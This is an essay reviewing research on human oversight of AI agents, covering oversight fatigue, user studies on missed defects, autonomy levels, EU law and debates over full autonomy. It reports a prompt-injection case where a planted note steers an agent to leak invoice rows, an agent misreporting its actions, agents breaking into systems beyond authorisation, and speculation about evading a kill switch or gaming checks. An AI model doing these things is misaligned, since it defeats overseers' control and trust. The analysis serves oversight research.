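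### How oversight can wear down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. An overseer has to follow what the agent is doing, judge whether the next step makes sense, and know the work well enough to take over. People maintain these abilities largely by doing the work themselves. As an agent gets better, people practise less and have to step in less often. When it makes a serious mistake, they may be out of practice and not paying attention.

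Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about automated systems in general in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Automation, in her account, leaves operators poorly prepared for the rare cases when they are most needed. On the surfing site, someone who has arranged lessons for years knows which beach is dangerous for beginners in a strong wind. After a year of approving the agent's suggestions, they may be slower to notice a bad one, and a new colleague may never learn to spot one.

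Automation researchers describe an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who switch from doing a task to monitoring it lose track of it and find it harder to step in. Studies of AI users report over-reliance, weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. In one study, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though they call this initial evidence.

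They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If tired users quickly approve anything that sounds confident, training on those approvals could produce agents whose work is easy to approve but hard to check.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", but that claim goes further than this evidence. Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI or other automation, rather than people who spent months overseeing an agent. It also combines short lapses of attention, which a break might fix, with lasting loss of skill, which would require retraining.

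### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent whose mistakes the researchers had planned. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check that the participant could see. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality.

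Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and missed 43. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking overseers whether they are sure would reveal very little about whether they had missed something. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the extra time probably went into fixing the code.

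Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people did the tasks in that second order, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The study gives mixed support to the argument about skills. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, so expertise seems to help people oversee an agent. But participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it didn't follow anyone long enough to show whether skills decline.

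A better display might help people find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps. In the first study, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order when it had added only two, and a participant believed the log.

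The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident the agent was right (0.85). The estimates are rough, given the number of participants. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

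Some mistakes don't show up in the step that a person approves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note containing planted instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name looks ordinary, but sending it would give the auditor the raw rows that the user had ruled out.

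The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which would break the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
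| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence, such as that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests when the display stated the consequence than when it showed the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People still approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests with the best display. Real users might do worse, because they rarely see a forbidden request and would have less reason to be suspicious.

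*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how people coped with manipulative page designs when they did eight web tasks alone and when they oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

### What developers and employers can change

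Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow people down at important moments. For example, the surfing site could ask staff to enter their own refund figure before it shows the agent's, so that the agent's number doesn't influence theirs. It could also ask staff what assumption their approval rests on, or offer them several options instead of one to accept or reject.

They also want developers to ask people for fewer decisions. An agent could do harmless things without asking, ordinary code could check anything that doesn't require judgement, and staff could review related actions together.

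Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are forbidden. At the rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people shown the short description would approve five or six of the forbidden requests and refuse about 80 legitimate ones, taking about 4.5 hours at the median time per decision. With the best display, they would approve two or three forbidden requests, but they would refuse about 140 legitimate ones and take over 9 hours. If ordinary code could safely handle 900 of the requests, people could review the remaining 100 with the best display in under an hour.

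The proposals for employers include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Employers should also avoid rewarding people for approving an agent's actions. If the surfing company pays staff by the number of bookings, it should have someone else approve the agent's bookings.

Employers can also test overseers by planting known errors in the agent's work. A few errors are enough to reveal very poor checking. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors, about the rate for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, would catch all five planted errors only about 1% of the time. Telling good reviewers apart takes many more errors, because a reviewer who catches 80% would catch all five 33% of the time, and one who catches 90% would do so 59% of the time.

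Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these measures from research in other fields and added some of their own, so employers should treat them as ideas to test. Measuring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may start working to satisfy the metric. Breaks, rotation and planted errors seem the most promising, because they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

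People may simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as part of a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out learning. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done, though their confidence hardly changed. There was no comparison group without this feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement.

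### Allowing an agent less than it can do

A company can rely less on approvals if it restricts what its agent may do in the first place. In the framework of Zheng and colleagues, which grades capability and permission separately, capability runs from C1 (a model that recognises patterns) to C5 (a system that could run a whole operation). Permission runs from A1 to A5:

| Allowed level | Person's role | What the agent may do |
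|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Hands on" | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| A2 | "Instructions on" | Make recommendations, which people carry out |
| A3 | "Eyes on" | Carry out a workflow under supervision, if people approve its actions, can reverse them or have another way to limit the damage |
| A4 | "Mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step, even if some steps are irreversible |
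| A5 | "Mind off" | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set in advance |

A company starts at the allowed level that matches the agent's capability. If the risk there is too high, it moves down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

One of ExxonMobil's agents repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors when someone asks it to. One part of the system finds the gaps, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate the agent C4 because it plans and coordinates these steps to reach a goal. It doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt, which C5 would require.

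The company chose A3 over A4 because at A4 nobody would check each repair job, and a bad one could corrupt other systems that use the data. At A3, a supervisor approves the jobs that matter most. People can also compare the results with data known to be correct and reverse the repairs.

A second system, which advises oil-field engineers, is rated C3, but the company allows it only A2. If the company installs the wrong equipment in a well, it can't undo the mistake, and judging the advice takes engineering knowledge that the system may lack.

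Under this method, a company must explain why it allows an agent to act, but two companies could reach different answers because each assesses risk for itself. A3 also relies partly on a supervisor who may miss things, so the ability to reverse a repair could matter more than the supervisor's approval. A2 has a similar problem because engineers might follow bad advice. ExxonMobil has deployed both systems, but Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation to future work, so we don't yet know whether the method prevents accidents.

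### Levels that an agent can lose

A one-off rating can become outdated when the agent changes. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, propose that coding agents earn each level with evidence and lose it if their results get worse:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files, with a person approving | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report of how often work comes back unchecked |
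| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval for each step | A check behind every claim that work is finished, or a visible warning; no leaked passwords or keys |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on one another's work | Exact file versions for every handover, and checks behind at least 95% of claims that work is finished |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within set policies | A signed record of where each file came from, tests of the results, and automatic loss of the level if results get worse |

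A company would grant an agent a level of autonomy for one type of task. If the company installed a new model that left more work unchecked, the agent would automatically drop to a lower level for that task.

Khan and Kumar have tried only the part of Soei that records what agents do, using 45 sessions from one developer between April and October 2026. They estimate that 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked as finished after making edits, only 136 (42%) had a check in between, far below the 95% they propose for L3.

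The recorder can't capture checks the developer made by hand outside the agent, so some of this work may have been checked after all. It also records only that a check ran, so even a failed test counts as evidence. Khan and Kumar plan to fix this, because the higher levels require distinguishing a pass from a failure. They have not built the system that would grant and remove levels.

Levels based on evidence should work best for failures that are common and easy to measure. An agent that would delete an important database once a year could keep its level until the first deletion. An agent might also learn to run trivial checks to improve its score.

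Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Other developers, and even other agents, could read the certificate before working with the agent.

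The certificate would apply only to one environment and one set of models, prompts and tools. If the surfing company gave its certified agent a refund function, the certificate would lapse, because the new function creates situations in which the agent might need approval. The company would have to apply again, though a small change could get a faster review. The outside body would need a clear rule about which changes void a certificate, since developers may adjust their prompts every week.

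A certificate would also limit only an agent's independence, not the damage it could do with its user's approval. At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the user approves consequential actions, but no certificate can ensure that the user reads the requests. Feng and colleagues leave this problem open and also ask how to stop a badly behaved agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They propose certificates but report no trial of them.

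### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't number those levels or attach duties to them. Its duties for high-risk systems depend mainly on what a system is for. A level 1 program that scores job applicants could be high-risk, while an agent that books surfing lessons unattended probably wouldn't be.

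Providers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override it. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that the systems themselves cannot override. Such limits would keep working even if the overseer stopped paying attention.

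The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

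Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if technical standards are late. Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, for example, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which would cover a surfing site with customers in the EU. The July regulation names "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for what assessment bodies are qualified to assess.

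It is not yet clear how authorities will test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Any system with an approval button might pass a checklist, even if its users missed most silent defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' point that tiredness and sales targets can undermine oversight however well a developer designs the display.

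Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework, which is guidance rather than law, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it, and to define when a person must approve an action.

### Regulating what agents may do

US lawmakers are debating whether to limit how capable AI systems can become. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. In an opinion piece for Common Dreams, Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argues that Congress should also regulate what agents are allowed to do.

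His main reason is that authority is easier to observe than intelligence. People could argue for years about whether a model counts as superintelligent, but an agent either can or cannot reach a protected database, run code or make payments. Under his proposal, a program that summarises memos would face few rules, but an agent that can change a company's live systems would need an isolated environment, limited credentials, detailed logs, a reliable way to shut it down, and human approval for high-impact actions.

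This approach fits the earlier refund example, in which a limit on one function cut the largest possible loss at level 5 from €500,000 to €300. It would also let companies deploy low-risk agents quickly, which Tsipursky wants.

However, regulators can't judge permissions one at a time, because reasonable permissions can combine to cause harm, as in the invoice example. An agent with 10 permissions has 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, even ignoring the order of use. Most of these combinations are harmless, but somebody has to find the harmful ones.

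An alternative is to write rules about results, such as "raw invoice data must not leave the company". Hossain and colleagues built software that enforces such rules by recording what each file was made from. When the agent copies raw rows into `report.csv`, the software records that the file came from those rows, and it does the same for any copy of the file. Before the agent sends a file, the software compares this record with the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. Its strict setting blocks both forbidden and unknown actions.

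In tests without human approvers, the software detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions. For one agent, using it to block actions cut the share of forbidden effects that happened from 43.3% to 5.0%. We can't compare these results directly with the 24.2% of forbidden requests that people approved, because the tests were different. The software depends on clear instructions from the user and can miss effects it has no way to observe.

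Rules about permissions also rely on an agent being unable to get around its limits, which depends partly on its capability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without authorisation. A list of permissions describes fairly well what an agent can do if it can't find security flaws, but an agent that can find them may be able to do more than the list allows. Regulators would therefore still have to test capabilities to know how strong the limits need to be. Tsipursky also recommends such tests, under conditions that resemble real use, to find out which capabilities become dangerous once an agent has real authority.

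## Should fully autonomous agents be built?

Mitchell and colleagues think not. They don't number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. An agent that can write and run code without limits could override whatever control people have kept.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that partial autonomy lacks.
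4. Therefore, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The researchers support the first step with their analysis of 14 values. As the earlier refund example showed, handing over control can make the worst case much worse even if it lowers the average harm. It might well lower the average, since people also make mistakes and a careful agent could issue fewer wrong refunds than a tired employee. Some supporters of full autonomy hope that AI could offset human error and irrationality. But the more severe worst case is enough for the argument to continue, as long as full autonomy offers nothing that would justify the extra risk.

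### What do the nuclear false alarms show?

The researchers' main historical example is a Cold War false alarm. In 1980, they write, computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems.

The year is probably wrong. The article they cite, from UPI (2019), describes an alarm on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning display. The Pentagon blamed further alarms in June 1980 on a faulty 46-cent chip, but those showed 2 missiles and then 200.

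Other accounts also mix details from the two years. The Arms Control Association dates a phone call about 2,200 missiles to June 1980 but blames the simulation software. The detail about bomber crews doesn't show which year is meant, because the Union of Concerned Scientists says crews boarded their planes in November 1979 too.

The phone call went to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. His military assistant, William Odom, first told him that about 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the US had to strike back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

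Having a person involved was not enough, because Brzezinski believed the false report for as long as it was his only evidence. A second source that the fault hadn't affected prevented a disaster.

The alarm is also a poor example of an autonomous system going wrong, because people still decided whether to launch. They came closest to giving up control with the military's command network, which UPI says could order preparations for war by itself, including sending bombers into the air. A person may also have made the original mistake. UPI blames an officer who loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine, although the Archive calls the story of a wrong tape a distortion.

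Other episodes from the period fit the researchers' worry better. In the autumn of 1979, Odom argued against a plan to launch missiles in response to electronic warnings because he thought the warning systems were not good enough (National Security Archive, 2019). The Soviet Union later developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic strike if it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions. A few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

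In 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. His decision is a much better example of the human judgement that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve.

However, a handful of false alarms that people caught don't show how reliably people catch them. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The history is good evidence that nobody should leave an irreversible action to one system with one source of evidence, but it is much less relevant to an agent that sorts weather forecasts.

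### Does more automation mean less human control?

Mitchell and colleagues write that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people cede. Their table divides control over each kind of decision between people and the system, and at level 5 the system has all of it. This makes control look like a fixed quantity, which one side loses whenever the other gains.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticises Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for suggesting that automation can increase only if human control decreases. He measures the two separately and recommends designs that are high on both.

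On the surfing site, an employee who books every lesson by hand has a lot of control and little automation. An agent that answers customers all day could be highly automated and firmly under human control if staff set a refund limit, can see what it has done, and can undo any booking. Without those safeguards, the same agent would still be highly automated but barely under control.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats too much automation and too much human control as separate failures, each with its own risks. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives an example of too much automation. Trading programs could destabilise a market before any trader had time to react, so a trader's authority to stop them would be of little use.

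People can make fewer decisions and still have more control over what an agent does, if control means setting limits, seeing the results and reversing mistakes. A €300 limit in an agent's refund function, for example, probably protects a company better than an employee who approves refunds at the end of a long day. But if control means deciding on each action, giving the agent more autonomy does reduce it, because nobody can consider 5,000 refunds individually while a program issues them at full speed.

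So when an agent chooses each step, people can still keep or even strengthen their control over the outcome. This undermines the general claim that more autonomy means less control. But the argument doesn't extend to an agent that is fully autonomous in the narrow sense, whose code runs beyond any predefined constraint, because that agent lacks the limits that would keep human control high.

At the top of the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user's only control over an agent is an emergency off switch, which helps only if the user notices the problem in time. Suppose a faulty program refunds €100 on each of 5,000 bookings, at ten refunds a second. It finishes in just over eight minutes. An employee who presses the switch after five minutes saves €200,000, but the company has already lost €300,000. An agent that can write and run any code might also be able to copy itself to another computer,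 where the switch wouldn't reach it. We don't know how likely that is for a given agent, but people shouldn't rely on a safeguard that the agent's own code could get around.

Limits can disappear by accident, which is a harder problem for the researchers. In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, a setup mistake left the models connected to the internet, though nobody at Anthropic had set out to build an unconstrained agent. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would do little to prevent such cases unless it also required developers to check that their limits work.

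### What could full autonomy add?

Mitchell and colleagues report finding no clear benefit of fully autonomous agents in their review of research and product descriptions available by early 2025. This is weaker than showing that no benefit exists. The claim also needs to be about what full autonomy adds over partial autonomy, since agents that people partly control can already save time and do useful work.

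Feng and colleagues think the risks of their top level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. In one, the information is too complex for the user to follow, and stepping in introduces errors that the agent would have avoided.

Suppose an agent gets 980 of 1,000 answers right. A reviewer who can't really follow the work corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 49 of the right ones. There are now 61 wrong answers instead of 20. More generally, if the agent is wrong with probability *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones, reviewing reduces the number of errors only if:

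*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *e* at 2% and *c* at 40%, the reviewer would have to spoil less than about 0.8% of the right answers. This gets harder as the agent improves.

The reviewer may still be worth having if some errors do much more harm than others. If each of the agent's own mistakes does 100 times as much harm as an answer the reviewer spoils, the reviewer reduces the total harm from 2,000 units to 1,249. Where reviewing does more harm than good, that is a reason not to edit every answer, but people could still limit which files the agent can change.

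The other exception is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. Feng and colleagues think careful development may be justified there. Their apparent disagreement with Mitchell and colleagues is mostly about definitions. An agent in a closed environment can be at Feng and colleagues' top level, because no user takes part in its work, but it isn't fully autonomous by the narrow definition, because the environment constrains it.

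Proofs about software are one example of how much people could gain by not watching an agent's every step. Such a proof shows that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a separate program checks each step of the reasoning. Experts can take years to write these proofs by hand, so an AI model that wrote them reliably would save a great deal of work.

People could trust a proof without watching the model write it, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. They would still have control, since they decide what has to be proved and the checker applies that standard more strictly than a human reviewer could. They would control what they accept rather than how the agent works.

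That kind of control has gaps. A proof covers only the property that people wrote down. For example, it might show that a program can't crash with a memory error, but only if the input stays below a certain size. The checker also doesn't limit what an agent does while it looks for a proof. An agent with internet access could break into another organisation's computers to get more processing power and still return a valid proof, so it would need a sandbox as well. And most tasks, such as finding a beach that is suitable for a nervous beginner, have no such checker.

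Speed is another possible benefit. Aircraft collision avoidance systems can steer two planes away from each other, and pilots normally defer to them in a split-second emergency because waiting for a person could be fatal. But the pilot can still override the system, which does one narrow job that engineers have tested. So this example too supports letting a machine act without approval, but it doesn't justify removing the machine's limits.

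In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) consider a broader version of the point, that human involvement slows social progress. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and leave them feeling less valued. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the claim about speed. A better reply is that people can stop approving each step and still control the limits, as they can with proofs.

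None of these examples shows a benefit that depends on having no constraints. But agents that write and run their own code can be very useful without supervision. AIDE², for example, improved another agent's program over eight days without human intervention. If "fully autonomous" broadly means any agent that creates and runs new code, the claim that such agents have no clear benefit is false, and a ban would cover ordinary coding assistants. Under the narrow meaning, the claim still stands, and the conclusion seems right for agents that can reach money, private data or other people's computers. That conclusion is also less restrictive than the paper's title suggests, because developers could still build very independent agents as long as something reliable limits what they can affect.

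### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

Some critics object to autonomous systems because there may be nobody to blame when they cause harm, however rarely that happens. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control and predict what it does. If the machine keeps learning while people use it, he argued, nobody may have enough control over its behaviour to deserve the blame.

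Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers can say that they didn't choose the target, and the commander can say that nobody could have predicted the attack. Punishing the weapon makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

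The surfing agent could raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it writes the `score` function so that it favours big waves, and a beginner who follows its advice gets hurt. The company hadn't seen that rule, and the model's developer didn't know about the beach.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to explain how people can stay responsible for systems that act on their own. "Meaningful human control" was already a popular phrase in debates about weapons, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. A person in the loop isn't enough, since that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. The paper proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

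Tracking requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One example is a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to do well until somebody noticed that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The `score` function fails in the same way. The company wants customers to have a good and safe lesson, but the function responds only to waves and wind.

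Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to recognise that others may rightly blame them for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who let the surfing agent advise beginners, knowing it made up its own safety rules, would be responsible for the injury even though they never saw the `score` function.

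*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* emphasises how well a system's behaviour tracks its controllers' reasons, rather than whether they are steering it. On this account, a person can be in control without deciding on each action. Tracking is a matter of degree, and a very independent system could track its controllers' reasons well.

Not everyone accepts this. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. At the other extreme, Roorda argues that NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets are enough. He says the weapon will act as commanders intend if they follow those procedures, and that they are to blame if they don't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that current rules will be enough for every future weapon.

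Courts may also be less troubled by the gap than philosophers are. In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, the judge held the officials, not ChatGPT, responsible. That was an easy case, though, since the program only answered questions. It would be harder to blame the owner of an agent that had written thousands of lines of code for a purpose nobody foresaw.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. The company may want to fill its lessons, the customer may want excitement, and a safety regulator may want both to be more careful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about this, and note that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the idea remains vague and contested in law.

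Tracing is the more useful condition for the case against full autonomy. It requires somebody to be able to understand the possible effects of the agent they switch on. A developer can understand the possible effects of a sandboxed agent without predicting its code, because the sandbox limits what any code could do. Without such limits, there may be nobody who understands them. This gives Mitchell and colleagues a further reason to reject unconstrained agents, but again it does not apply to every agent that writes code. Responsibility is also no substitute for safety, because knowing who is to blame does not undo harm such as the deletion of a database.

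### Running its own code or choosing its own goals?

In *Fully autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig reserves "full autonomy" for the ability to decide one's own goals, which is what autonomy usually means in philosophy. He points out that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work out by itself how to reach a goal that people have set. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its route and speed, but not whether to drive at all.

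Suppose the company gives its surfing agent unlimited code and internet access, tells it to fill as many lessons as possible, and leaves it alone. Whether that agent is fully autonomous depends on whom we ask:

| Source | What makes an agent fully autonomous | Does this agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, narrow definition | It writes and runs code beyond predefined constraints | Yes |
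| Feng and colleagues | The user can only watch it or switch it off | Yes |
| Adewumi and colleagues | It develops its own objectives, without responsible human oversight | No, unless it starts setting its own objectives |
| Totschnig | It can change its final goal | No, unless it replaces the goal of filling lessons |

Mitchell and colleagues' argument depends only on an agent being able to run code without limits. Such an agent could do a lot of damage while sticking to its goal, for example by sending spam to thousands of people or breaking into a competitor's booking system. In Anthropic's incidents, the models broke into real systems while pursuing the task they had been given. A program that chose its own goals but could only print text would have no direct way to act on them.

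Adewumi and colleagues need the claim about goals because one of their main worries is that an AI system might replace a harmless goal with one that threatens humanity. Their position is also partly true by definition, since they count a system as fully autonomous only if it lacks responsible human oversight and then conclude that such systems should have it. The substantive question is what that oversight involves, which they leave to developers and others in each field.

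Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could choose its final goal. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that a rational agent would not change its final goal, because it judges every action by its current goal and would be less likely to achieve that goal if it adopted another. If the surfing agent's only goal is to fill lessons, it has no reason to switch to improving customers' holidays, because it would then fill fewer lessons.

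Totschnig thinks this is based on doubtful assumptions about goals and values. An agent with a general understanding of the world might come to see its goal differently. For instance, it might ask whether a lesson counts as filled if the customer booked by accident and never turns up. He claims that such an agent is possible, not that anybody could build one today.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that an AI system might change its goals, but for more practical reasons. No system can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, so it could change its own goal by mistake. It might also not be designed to look for the best action every time, since a good enough one is often much quicker to find.

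Dennis disagrees that a fully autonomous agent must be able to change its final goal. An agent with the fixed goal of serving humanity could take up and drop so many smaller goals that most people would call it autonomous. She also suggests that we might be able to build in the values a system uses to choose its goals. The system could then be both fully autonomous and friendly, if we could specify our values accurately.

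### Would general AI have to be fully autonomous?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. If AGI had to be fully autonomous, a ban on full autonomy would also rule out AGI and whatever it might contribute to solving problems like hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this view to Totschnig. They answer that any AGI should not be fully autonomous, because people should always keep some control.

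"Autonomy" has two meanings in this exchange. Totschnig discusses whether an AI system could choose its own goals, while the researchers object to letting a system write code without limits. Even if a general AI came to choose its own goals, nobody would have to give it an internet connection or a bank account. The researchers can therefore accept Totschnig's view and still ask developers to limit what such a system can do.

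Their answer is weaker if they also hope to control what the system wants. In Dennis's summary, Totschnig argues that choosing the right goals for a superintelligent system in advance is bound to fail, because a genuine intelligence would be able to change them. If so, developers would have to rely entirely on outside limits, such as sandboxes and permissions. These limits are hardest to trust with such a system, since it may find security flaws its developers missed.

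We could also question whether general AI would resemble us in this respect. The philosopher Pär Segerdahl (2022) suspects that the discussion follows an unstated rule of projecting the right human self-image onto future AI, and he asks whether that is a meaningful aim. AI systems have already proved famous mathematical conjectures that people gave them, and they could perhaps do most intellectual work this way without ever choosing a purpose of their own.

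*Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs* argues that rules designed to protect human interests are a permissible basis for AI ethics only while we don't aim to create AI with human-level autonomy. This raises a moral problem for anyone who wants to build general AI and keep it under control, because if a system could decide for itself what to live for, people would have to ask whether they were entitled to keep it in a sandbox. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem if developers never build systems with that much autonomy, but there is no agreed test yet for whether a system has it.
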